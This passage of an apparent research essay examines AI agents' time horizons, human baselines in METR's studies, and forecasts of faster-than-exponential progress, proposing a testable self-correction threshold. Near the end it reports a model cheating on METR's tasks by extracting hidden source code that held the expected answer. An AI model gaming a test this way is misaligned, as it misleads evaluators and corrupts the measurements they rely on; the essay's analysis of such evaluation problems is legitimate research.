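This is the worst case, because any mixture of easy and hard tasks with the same average accuracy would give a higher rate of repeated success. The gap between accuracy and repeated success widens until accuracy reaches about 74%, then closes quickly. So an agent whose accuracy rose smoothly could seem to fall behind on robustness for several generations and then catch up within one or two, without crossing any threshold in how it works. Most of the newer agents in HAL average between 60% and 80%, where this calculation predicts the largest gap.

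None of the HAL results shows such a catch-up yet. Most models, including weak ones, already scored close to the maximum for tolerating failing tools, so there was little room for a late jump. GPT-5.5 got a perfect score for handling paraphrases on τ-bench, but so did Claude 3 Haiku, which solved only a fifth of the tasks. The Gemini comparisons cover just two models in each line, too few to distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one. The newer Gemini models still lost between 6 and 13 points when the wording changed.

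The test conditions also make the size of the gap somewhat uncertain. Rabanser and colleagues used one software set-up for each benchmark, and a different one might have made the agents more consistent. They point out that setting randomness to zero may overstate consistency, because developers sometimes need some randomness to get the best accuracy.

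## How self-correction could be compared with human performance

Almost every result so far compares models with one another, so it is unclear whether people would do better on the same tasks. The most direct attempt to find out is *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It replaces METR's 50% time horizon with a human-relative horizon, the task length up to which a model is more reliable than the people who attempted METR's tasks.

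The case for this measure is that people may not reach 50% on very long tasks of this kind either. METR's curve for people, extended to month-long tasks, predicts a success rate of about 3% if a month is counted as 730 hours, or about 7% if it is counted as 167 working hours. A model held to a fixed 50% threshold might therefore never count as matching people, even if it far outperformed them.

### Where the two curves cross

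METR's logistic curve is a straight line when the vertical axis shows the logarithm of the odds of success. For a task of length t,

log-odds of success = α + β·log t.

Here α sets the height of the line and β its slope, which is negative because success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the model's line equal to the human one gives the length at which they cross:

log t = (α_model − α_human) / (β_human − β_model).

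When task length is on a base-2 logarithmic scale, the slope is the change in the log-odds of success each time the task doubles in length. The slope was −0.38 for people and −0.58 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so each doubling multiplied people's odds of success by 0.68 and the model's by 0.56. The model was ahead on short tasks, but its odds fell faster, and people overtook it at 440 minutes. As the two slopes approach each other, the crossing point grows without limit. If they become equal while the model's line is higher, the model is ahead at every length.

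GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, compared with 98 minutes for people, and was more reliable than people on tasks up to about 4.5 hours long. The human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

Much of that difference comes from the angle at which the lines cross. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, models had an average slope of roughly −0.6 on METR's original tasks. If every model had that slope, each doubling of the 50% horizon would multiply the human-relative horizon by 2^(0.6/(0.6 − 0.38)), or about 6.6. A doubling time of 6.8 months would then fall to 2.5 months, even though no model had become better at maintaining its success rate on longer tasks.

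### Exponential or hyperbolic growth

The post also compares how well two curves fit the trend. An exponential curve doubles at a steady pace, while a hyperbolic one doubles faster and faster and reaches infinity on a particular date. The post uses Akaike weights, which divide the support between the two curves after penalising the hyperbola for its extra adjustable number. For the 50% horizon, the two were nearly tied, with 0.55 for the exponential and 0.45 for the hyperbola. For the human-relative horizon, the hyperbola got 0.99.

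The post's author warns that this result is sensitive to which models are included. The analysis left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which lay far from the later trend. The hyperbola predicted that models would beat METR's baseline at every length in September 2026. Extending the trend in slopes instead gave a date around 2029, but that trend was noisy, with release date explaining only about 30% of the variation. September 2026 has passed, but none of METR's tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so they can't show whether models or people are ahead on much longer tasks.

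The hyperbola also depends on models' slopes moving towards the human slope, and the evidence for that is weak. When METR (2026) tested different curves on held-out tasks, a single slope shared by all models predicted success better than a separate slope for each. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on 11 of 12 measures. If models share a slope steeper than the human one, the human-relative horizon can grow quickly but never becomes infinite. However, the slopes could still be changing too slowly to detect with about 230 tasks.

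### From 444 billion minutes to 36

Claude Opus 4.5 came out when the post's analysis was nearly finished. Its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. Its 50% horizon was only 4 hours 49 minutes, but its slope was −0.40, almost the same as the human −0.38.

The next table shows how much depends on that small difference. It keeps the 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and changes only the model's slope:

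| Model's slope | Task length at which people overtake it |
|---|---|
| −0.60 | 1.3 days |
| −0.50 | 6 days |
| −0.45 | 71 days |
| −0.42 | 16 years |
| −0.40 | 460,000 years |
| −0.38 | Never |

The fifth row differs from the post's figure because the published slopes are rounded. No test with a few hundred tasks can distinguish a slope of −0.40 from one of −0.45. The estimate also predates March 2026, when METR corrected an error that had made its fitted curves slightly too shallow. The correction would have moved Claude's slope away from −0.38, though the human curve may have contained the same error.

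The comparison is just as sensitive to the estimate of human performance. METR's curve gives people a 22% chance of success on 16-hour tasks. The post instead assumes that better-motivated people would succeed 50% of the time, and draws a flatter human line through that point without changing α. Claude's human-relative horizon then falls to 35.9 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.4 minutes.

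The success rates behind these two results are much less dramatic:

| Task length | Claude Opus 4.5 | METR's baseline | Hypothetical stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 85% | 74% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 57% | 73% |
| 4 hours | 53% | 38% | 62% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 22% | 50% |

Claude is 11 to 15 points ahead of METR's baseline at each of these lengths. Against the stronger baseline, it is slightly ahead on the shortest tasks and 17 points behind on the longest. The crossing point moves by a factor of 12 billion because the lines are nearly parallel. A table of gaps at stated lengths would therefore report such comparisons better than a single horizon. Even a real lead at every length would be weak evidence about very long tasks, where both curves predict almost certain failure. The post's author doesn't claim that Claude had reached human level at programming, and concludes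 that accurate projections need better human baselines.

### The people behind the baseline

METR's human data are unusually extensive for AI research. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of how benchmarks are built, found that 146 papers presented a human baseline and 305 did not. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Participants averaged about five years of relevant experience. On the longer tasks, they worked in the same software environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating.

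Most of the longer tasks came from a collection called HCAST. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* uses HCAST's documentation to criticise how METR found and paid the participants. METR recruited 140 people, mainly through its employees' professional networks, and paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. One bonus rewarded success, and a larger one went to whoever finished a task fastest.

This scheme suited METR's purpose of measuring how long tasks take people who complete them, but it was a poor way to measure how often people succeed. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it encouraged participants to guess quickly or give up so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Because METR paid for up to eight hours per task, they would have expected a human 50% horizon of around eight hours. They got about 1.5 hours, which they consider artificially low. They also report 286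 successes but give the number of attempts as 558 in one place and about 460 in another, so the overall success rate was either 51% or 62%.

METR's eight-hour limit made the human success rate hardest to measure on the 16-hour tasks, which matter most to the comparison because they decide Claude's result. Someone who would have finished in 12 hours counts as a failure. Models had no comparable limit, because METR gave them enough computation for their performance to level off.

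Other choices affect the human curve at both ends. On a set of eight-hour machine-learning tasks, METR set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours, so a large share of people had to fail by definition. These people could also use AI tools, which may have raised the mark. METR's own employees, not contractors, did the tasks that take less than a minute, and METR dropped any of those tasks that more than one person had failed. A line through all these results therefore partly reflects differences in who did the tasks and under what rules.

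Each task also has few human attempts, typically about four according to Nguyen and Fithian. If two of four people succeed, the true success rate could be from 7% to 93%. METR has no usable human result for 29% of the tasks in the current set, so it relies on an expert's estimate of how long each of those tasks takes. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes one such case, in which METR's data listed the easy version of a task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

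Critics disagree about whether METR's task lengths are too long or too short, and both sides could be right about different tasks. Witkin argues that hourly pay rewarded people for working slowly. The HCAST contributor argues that METR underestimated the length of hard tasks because it averaged only successful attempts and limited most attempts to eight hours.

Errors in task length matter less than errors in success rates when comparing models with humans. If METR had listed every task at twice its true length, the crossing point would also double, but the same side would still be ahead on every task. When people give up on tasks they could have finished, their measured success rate is too low, and no matching error lowers the model's.

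The result also depends on which people METR chose. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from METR's software and found that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One issue took a maintainer five minutes to fix and a contractor 81. The sample was only five issues, but METR (2026) likewise expects top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, to be faster than its participants. A comparison with humans is therefore incomplete without information about how well they knew the field and the project.

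METR has practical reasons for these compromises. One of its researchers, replying to the HCAST contributor, said the human attempts cost more than $150,000.

### Success is not the same as correction

Like any other time horizon, the human-relative horizon would reflect only whether people and models finish tasks, even with a perfect baseline. Suppose a person makes ten mistakes on a task and has a 95% chance of repairing each, while a model makes one and has a 60% chance of repairing it. If any unrepaired mistake ruins the task, both succeed about 60% of the time, although the person is far better at correcting mistakes.

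Pooling people with different skills could produce both the flatter human slope and the low human κ, so the slope doesn't show better self-correction either.

Records of the work itself are more informative. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed attempts by an early GPT-4 model and by OpenAI's later o1. In 12 of its 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed, while o1 did so in two of 32. This is direct evidence that o1 adapted better to its mistakes, but it can't be used to calculate an ECR because it leaves out the mistakes that each model corrected in successful attempts. GPT-4 abandoned the task too early in eight cases and o1 in 16, perhaps because the tasks o1 still failed were harder.

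METR's recordings of people could supply the matching human data. Its researchers have already watched 50 of these recordings to see how participants spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, participants spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Someone could check the same recordings for mistakes and record when the participant noticed each one and whether the fix worked.

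### What studies of people can supply

For decades, psychologists have studied how people correct their own answers, but they usually haven't recorded all the data needed for a comparison with AI. In *Counterfactual Thinking and the First Instinct Fallacy* (2005), Kruger, Wirtz and Miller examined eraser marks on the multiple-choice exams of more than 1,500 psychology students. About 51% of changes turned a wrong answer into a right one, 25% did the reverse, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another.

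Helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by two to one, so changing answers helped overall. These shares are not enough to calculate the ECR or the EIR, which also depend on how many first answers were right. Suppose students answered 1,000 questions and changed 40 answers, with 20 changes helping, 10 hurting and 10 making no difference. If 800 first answers were right, the ECR is 10% and the EIR 1.25%. If 600 were right, the ECR is 5% and the EIR about 1.7%. Researchers could calculate both rates by using the final scores and the changes to work out how many first answers were right.

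About 49% of the students' changed exam answers ended up wrong, compared with between 53% and 94% of the models' changed answers in the study by Nilayam and colleagues. These figures are not directly comparable, because students chose which answers to revisit, probably starting with those they doubted, whereas the researchers prompted the models to reconsider answers whether or not there was any reason to. The exam questions were also different and perhaps easier.

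Allwood's *Error Detection Processes in Statistical Problem Solving* (1984) comes closer to how models self-correct. Students thought aloud while solving statistics problems, which revealed the mistakes they made and which ones they noticed. They caught slips in carrying out a method more readily than flaws in the method itself. Because this design includes the errors students missed, it makes it possible to calculate an ECR. An EIR is harder to calculate because researchers must decide what counts as a correct step before counting how many the students made incorrect.

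In inspection studies, researchers set the number of errors in advance. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Panko planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and asked 60 students to find them. Students found 63% working alone and 83% in groups of three. These rates measure how well people detect someone else's mistakes. Measuring an ECR would also require the students to repair the errors they found, and measuring an EIR would require counting the correct cells they made incorrect.

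People may be worse at finding errors in their own work. Daneman and Stainton, in *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading* (1993), found that students missed more errors in their own essays than in other people's. Models have a similar blind spot in Tsui's tests. Comparing a model's review of its own answer with a person's inspection of a stranger's spreadsheet would therefore favour the person.

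| Type of study | Can it give an ECR? | Can it give an EIR? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed exam answers | Yes, if the number of wrong first answers is known | Yes, if the number of right first answers is known |
| Thinking aloud while solving problems | Yes, for the person's own errors | Only with an agreed way of counting correct steps |
| Inspecting planted errors | Only if people also make repairs | Only if researchers count correct parts made wrong |

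### A fair comparison

In a fair test, researchers would give people and models the same new problems, record every first answer, and then ask both groups to review all their answers along with their written working. Neither group should be told which answers are wrong, because then they wouldn't have to find the errors themselves. Researchers can then calculate each group's ECR and EIR from all the answers, including unchanged ones.

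Instead of reviewing their first answers, some people and models should solve the problems again without seeing those answers. If a fresh attempt corrects as many wrong answers as a review does, reviewing helps no more than a second try.

Studies should report results for natural and planted errors separately. Natural errors show how well people and models handle the mistakes they actually make, but people and models make different mistakes. Planted errors are the same for everyone, but they may be easier to spot. Researchers can plant them in work attributed to someone else or in the participant's own draft. Using the participant's own draft works better for models than for people, because people may remember what they wrote, while a model's only record of its earlier work is the text it is given.

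Researchers also have to adjust the results on natural errors for difficulty, to remove the selection effect. They can do this by applying the repair rates of people and the model to the same mixture of errors. Suppose that people repair 75% of slips and 30% of deeper errors, and a model repairs 80% and 35%. If slips make up 80% of people's errors but only 20% of the model's, the unadjusted ECRs are 66% for people and 44% for the model. With an even mixture of errors, the model leads by 57.5% to 52.5%.

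Researchers could pool the human and AI errors and give each one to new people and new models to repair, so that classifying the errors doesn't depend on anyone's impression of how deep they are. They would need to keep the human and AI repair rates separate, since an error that is obvious to a person may be hard for a model, and vice versa.

There is no obvious way to equate human time with model time, because a model may write in a minute what takes a person an hour. One solution is to test both with several limits on time or computation and report how the rates change, up to the point where raising the limit no longer helps. Another is to compare them at equal cost. Either is better than stopping people after eight hours while letting models run until they stop improving. Both should also have the same access to calculators, search and software tests, and people should not use an AI assistant.

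Participants should earn the same for a correct final answer whether or not they changed their first one. A bonus for every correction would encourage needless changes, and a bonus for speed would encourage people to skip the review. People who can leave early for better-paid work will do so, as METR's participants did.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, offers a useful list of what to publish: how many people took part, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, the conditions they worked under, and any differences from the AI test. METR has published much of this, so outsiders can identify the problems with its baseline. For self-correction, the list should also include the full counts behind both rates and separate results for people who know the material well and people new to it.

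The hours of human work required will limit such a study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between ECRs of 30% and 40%, researchers need about 350 errors from each side, and more if one person's errors resemble each other. People who answer 80% of questions correctly would have to answer about 1,750 to make 350 errors. At ten minutes each, including the review, that is roughly 290 hours of work. With eight-hour tasks it would be about 14,000 hours, more than five times METR's total. Planting one error in every attempt would cut this to about 2,800 hours, so for long tasks, planting errors may be the only practical way to make the comparison.

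## What a forecast of a threshold crossing would need

The best-known forecast of a sharp change in how long AI systems can work is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. The group gave substantial weight to time horizons growing faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Such growth would reach an infinite horizon on a particular date, which is the most extreme form of the threshold view.

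### Doublings that keep getting shorter

Suppose the horizon takes four months to double, and each later doubling takes d times as long as the previous one. If d is 1, growth is exponential. If d is below 1, the doubling times add up to a finite total of 4/(1 − d) months, after which the horizon would be infinite:

| d | Time for the first three doublings | Time until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|
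| 1.00 | 12.0 months | Never |
| 0.98 | 11.8 months | 16.7 years |
| 0.95 | 11.4 months | 6.7 years |
| 0.92 | 11.1 months | 4.2 years |
| 0.85 | 10.3 months | 2.2 years |

The last column ranges from about two years to never, but a year of measurements could hardly tell these rows apart, because three doublings take between 10 and 12 months in all of them.

The AI Futures Project's newer model has a setting like d, although it also tracks computing power and AI's own contribution to research. The default is 0.92, and changing it to 1 moves the model's date for superintelligence from 2034 to after 2045. In January 2026, METR noted that changing this setting alone can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding anywhere from 2028 to 2050. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, but we can't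 infer d from that figure.

### Whether human-level AI implies an infinite horizon

The forecasters expect d to be below 1 mainly for a conceptual reason. An AI that was better than people at everything could do any task that people can do, however long, so its horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is going to exist, growth must become faster than exponential at some point.

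One reply is that this argument is circular. If human-level AI requires faster-than-exponential growth, someone who sees only exponential growth could just as well conclude that the current path doesn't lead to human-level AI. An AI could also be far more capable than people and still have a finite horizon of, say, a thousand years.

Another reply concerns errors that the AI can't undo, such as deleting the only copy of some data. If H(t) is the hazard rate added up over a task of length t, then

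success rate = exp(−H(t)),

and the 50% horizon is infinite only if H(t) never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. A constant hazard rate eventually exceeds that total, however small it is. So does a hazard rate that falls in proportion to 1/t, because the sum of 1/t has no upper limit. An infinite horizon requires the hazard rate to fall faster than that. Neither the Weibull curve nor METR's logistic curve allows this, whatever values researchers fit to them.

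A finite horizon can still be very long. With one unrecoverable error per 10,000 hours of work, the 50% horizon is about 6,900 hours, or three and a half working years. The reply therefore rules out an infinite horizon, but the horizon could still rise steeply when a model starts to repair its other mistakes quickly enough.

Jacob Hilton, a former mathematician who works on AI safety, made the same point to one of the *AI 2027* forecasters. He argued that a system that completes million-year tasks 99% of the time must do worse on ten-million-year tasks, even if each is just ten of the million-year tasks in a row. (In that case it would succeed about 90% of the time.) The forecaster called this the main argument against a date on which the horizon becomes infinite, but found it hard to believe that the most intelligent AI possible would almost always fail at tasks of some length. The forecaster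 tentatively guessed that such an AI would have an infinite horizon on a set of tasks with no bugs or ambiguities.

A model's human-relative horizon can be infinite even if the model still makes mistakes, because it only has to fail less often than people do. However, the hyperbolic fit to that measure depends on a weak human baseline.

### Skills for projects of any length

The forecasters also argue that some skills apply to tasks of any length. Going from one-hour to ten-hour programming tasks requires better planning, patience with subtle bugs and consistent error correction. They suggest that someone who can already make steady progress for a million years needs hardly any new skill to continue for ten million. If so, later doublings of task length should be easier than earlier ones.

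This part of their case is the closest to self-correction, and a model that reliably repairs its mistakes would plausibly improve on tasks of every length. Hilton doubts that such general skills exist. He says that combining ten projects of a million years each into one may itself be a hard problem, and he compares the argument to expecting chess programs to improve ever faster once they have learned tactics. The forecaster replied that the comparison fails because chess programs at that level may be approaching the limits of the game. Neither side has measured whether longer projects need fewer new skills, so their disagreement is mostly one of intuition.

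### Hilton's case against the fits

Hilton would give a faster-than-exponential fit to current time horizons less than 5% of the weight in a forecast. He accepts that progress has been faster recently but thinks the cause is temporary. Recent models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which developers had only just begun to scale up. Spending on it could grow very quickly from a low base, but not once it made up a large share of total spending.

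He also has a theoretical reason to expect exponential growth. A model working on tasks twice as long gets feedback half as often, so training it should take roughly twice as much computation. If computation grows exponentially, so should the horizon. He recommends forecasting one year ahead by extending the exponential trend from the past year, and five years ahead by extending the trend from the past five years. He expects growth to become faster than exponential eventually, when AI speeds up AI research, but thinks the current curve contains almost no information about when.

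The *AI 2027* forecaster agreed with most of this assessment of the data, so their dispute is about how much weight to give the conceptual arguments.

Hilton has since become less confident because of progress in mathematics. He cites an account by OpenAI researcher Noam Brown of how long a human mathematician would need to solve the problems that models could solve. That time rose roughly tenfold a year, from about five seconds to one minute, ten minutes and then 100 minutes. Extrapolating that trend, Brown did not expect AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous problems with a million-dollar prize, until perhaps 2028. By his account, AI solved one much sooner.

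Hilton says a careful study confirming this acceleration would be substantial evidence against his argument. Confirming it is difficult, partly because people hear about the open problems AI solves but not about similar ones it fails to solve. A commenter who looked at Epoch AI's mathematics scores saw no clear acceleration, apart from a possible jump with GPT-6 Astra. Hilton replied that such scores could rise steadily while the equivalent human time accelerates.

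### Naming the threshold in advance

A forecast that time horizons will "take off" is hard to refute, because almost any fast growth could count. The forecaster has to name a quantity, the critical value it will cross, and what will change when it does.

The balance between repairing mistakes and causing new ones is a better quantity to forecast than the time horizon alone or the break-even ratio for revision, because it decides whether uncorrected mistakes pile up in a long task. The time horizon has no critical value, and nothing in particular happens when it passes a day or a month. The break-even ratio does have a critical value, but the gain just beyond it is too small to be a useful predicted consequence.

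The forecast also needs a date by which the change must appear. In *AI 2027*, the faster-than-exponential line reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong page, noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes that August, so a model would have needed nearly ten times that horizon within five months to meet the forecast. In early 2026, a METR researcher put the 80% horizon of one of the latest models, probably Claude Opus 4.5, at 42 minutes. An exponential trend doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes would have reached about 40 minutes by the end of 2025.

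That miss counts against the particular line but not every version of the idea. The forecasters had given exponential growth equal weight, and a later version of their model let growth stay exponential up to some point and then accelerate. The forecaster in the exchange with Hilton admitted this option seemed "fairly ad hoc". Without a deadline, a forecaster can respond to each miss by moving the start of the acceleration.

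### A measure that moves first

To predict a crossing, researchers need something they can measure before it happens. Time horizons aren't suitable because they rise only after models can finish longer tasks. Wei and colleagues also found no usable warning in small models' loss.

Snell and colleagues (2024) made a more successful attempt in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They trained models that still scored no better than chance on a task on examples of that task. With this extra training, the ability appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would, and with more examples it appeared in weaker models still. They used the size of these shifts to estimate when the ability would appear without the extra training. On standard tests including GSM8K and MMLU, the method could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have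 the ability.

That does give advance warning, but not much. The largest GPT-3 model had 13 times as many parameters as the next largest, so a fourfold look ahead would not have covered the gap. The method also requires training examples of the ability being forecast, and examples of a model recovering from its own mistake ten hours into a project are harder to find than examples of arithmetic.

Later predictions worked well when they were based on a known mechanism, as with Yang and colleagues' rounds of revision and the number of votes MAKER needed. But in both cases the model already existed, and the researchers only had to predict what it would do over more rounds or steps. Predicting a future model's repair rate is harder because new training methods or data can change that rate abruptly.

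### Beating a smooth rival

A curve with a threshold can fit past results well just because it is flexible. A fair test compares its predictions with those of a smooth curve on results that neither curve was fitted to.

METR's past results can't yet settle the matter. On models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential trend fitted much better than a hyperbolic one. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* repeated the exercise with newer models up to GPT-5.2 and let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Four curves then fitted about equally well. One of them levels off and almost never reaches a horizon of a month. The other three reach long horizons at these average dates:

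| Growth in the horizon | 50% horizon of one month | 50% horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Faster than exponential (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Faster than exponential (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |

The post also fits a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. The fitting method starts with a range of plausible dates and narrows it as the data allow. The range barely changed, so the data held almost no information about the date. A precise date from such a fit would come almost entirely from the forecaster's assumptions.

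The table suggests when researchers might be able to distinguish the curves. The curves reach a one-month horizon ten months apart, but their uncertainty ranges overlap. To distinguish them sooner, researchers would need more precise measurements or a prediction about something other than the horizon.

### A change of slope is not a jump

Progress has sped up since 2024 on more than one measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that AI time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. METR's correction in March lowered some of the recent horizons, and later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

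Neither finding is a jump. When the doubling time falls from seven months to four, the horizon on the day of the change is the same on both trends. Six months later, the new trend's horizon is 1.6 times the old trend's, and after two years it is six times as long. The gap takes more than nine months to reach a factor of two, and METR's margin of error has usually been about a factor of two in each direction. For most of a year, a change of slope and one lucky result could therefore be mistaken for each other.

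A break in the trend doesn't show what caused it either. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Like Hilton, it attributed the change to reinforcement learning and predicted that slower growth would return in 2026 or 2027.

A newer break can look like a single step or a steeper slope, depending on which models are included. On 5 November 2026, METR published an investigation of Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), notes that the public models alone could suggest a single step up at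 Claude Mythos, with no other change in pace. When Anthropic's unreleased models are added, a steeper slope describes the scores better. There were only three of these models, according to Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026).

METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research, though Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for this. If METR is right, the feedback that Hilton expected has begun. But faster research could improve every skill at once without any change in how models handle mistakes. So even a clear faster-than-exponential trend would be weak evidence that models had crossed a self-correction threshold.

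### How many tasks it takes

Forecasts of very reliable AI face a simple statistical problem. Suppose a model completes n independent tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still plausible at the 95% level makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996, and the approximation works well unless n is small. A perfect record therefore proves less than it seems to:

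| Tasks completed without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 31 | 9% |
| 228 | 1.3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, so showing a failure rate below 0.1% would take about 4,700 tasks. Repeating the same tasks is a poor substitute for running new ones. Six runs on each of five tasks show how steady a model is on those five, but give little evidence about whether there is a sixth task it would always fail.

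METR also reached the same figure, estimating that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks would have to be faulty. If 2% were faulty, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

The human time needed rises quickly as tasks get longer. With one person per task, 3,000 eight-hour tasks would take 24,000 hours, more than nine times the human time used in METR's original study.

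### What METR's current tasks can show

METR's main suite is far smaller than this among long tasks, where size matters most. *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (2026). A METR statistician commenting on the LessWrong post about trajectories estimated that people had completed only about five of the 30 longest tasks, so the lengths of the others are expert guesses.

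The original suite also had few mid-length tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, another LessWrong post, counted 14 that took one to four hours, the range in which the best models improved during 2025. The task topics were public, and many involved cybersecurity contests or machine learning, areas in which AI developers were already working to improve their models. Targeted training could therefore raise a model's time horizon without making it better at long tasks in general.

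With so few tasks, small choices can change the estimates a lot. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours, as Timothy B. Lee reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). When METR left out the public tasks, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few long ones. METR also tried counting every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This made the model's record strictly better but reduced its estimated horizon to nine hours, because the fitted curve became steeper and fell sooner.

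Cheating caused an even larger spread for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In its June 2026 evaluation, METR defined cheating as any attempt to exploit bugs in the test environment or use methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Depending on how METR scored such attempts, the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours. The difference is over four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. METR considers neither figure reliable. The choice of scoring rule could determine whether a forecast of a jump came true, so a forecast has to specify the rule beforehand.

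METR has been changing its methods in response. Its February 2026 progress report described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 that September used five tasks chosen to show how the model might affect AI research. Such tasks can reveal what a model can do, but five are far too few to establish a low failure rate.

METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people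 at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit neither a general slowdown nor a threshold beyond which models can handle every kind of long task. Forecasters should therefore specify which kind of work their forecast covers.

### A forecast that could fail

A better forecast would predict how one model's success changes with task length. If c is the chance per step that an uncorrected mistake causes another, and r is the chance per step that the model repairs the original mistake, the critical value of c/r is 1.

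Take the earlier example, in which c is 0.10 and fresh mistakes arise at 0.01 per step. If each mistake spreads and gets repaired independently of the others, the chance of finishing with no uncorrected mistakes is approximately:

| Steps | r = 0.08 (c/r = 1.25) | r = 0.12 (c/r = 0.83) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% | 85% |
| 400 | 38% | 84% |
| 1,600 | 3% | 84% |

The two models' success rates differ by only 14 percentage points on short tasks, but on long ones the first almost always fails, while the second does about as well as before. Under a smooth alternative, a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6, which is typical of METR's results, the second model's success rate would instead fall from 85% to 68% at 400 steps and 41% at 1,600.

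Such a forecast could use software projects in which each step is a change that depends on earlier ones. Researchers would plant mistakes in projects of 100 changes and measure c and r, then publish both rates and the two predictions before running anything longer. The forecast might read:

*By the end of 2028, a publicly available model will have a c/r below 1, with the whole 95% interval below 1. If its rates match those in the right-hand column, it will finish at least 65% of projects of 1,600 changes with no uncorrected mistakes.*

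The date and rates are only illustrative. The 65% mark allows for some mistakes that the model can't repair. If one new mistake in 100 were permanent, success at 1,600 changes would be about 71% instead of 84%, still well above the rival's 41%. With 200 projects, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way, so this test needs far fewer tasks than proving a failure rate of 0.1%. It also needs no human completion times, because it compares the model with itself.

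The projects would have to be new and private. Researchers would check them for faults and count any cheating as a failure. Researchers would also draw the changes for short and long projects from the same pool, so that the long projects contained more changes but not harder ones. The model would have the same tools at every project length.

If a model had the rates in the right-hand column but finished only about 41% of the long projects, the predicted consequence would be wrong and the smooth rival would be right. If a model with a c/r clearly above 1 did equally well on projects of every length, c/r would be the wrong quantity to watch. If no model had a c/r below 1 by the end of 2028, the forecast would be wrong about the date, even if a later model crossed the threshold.
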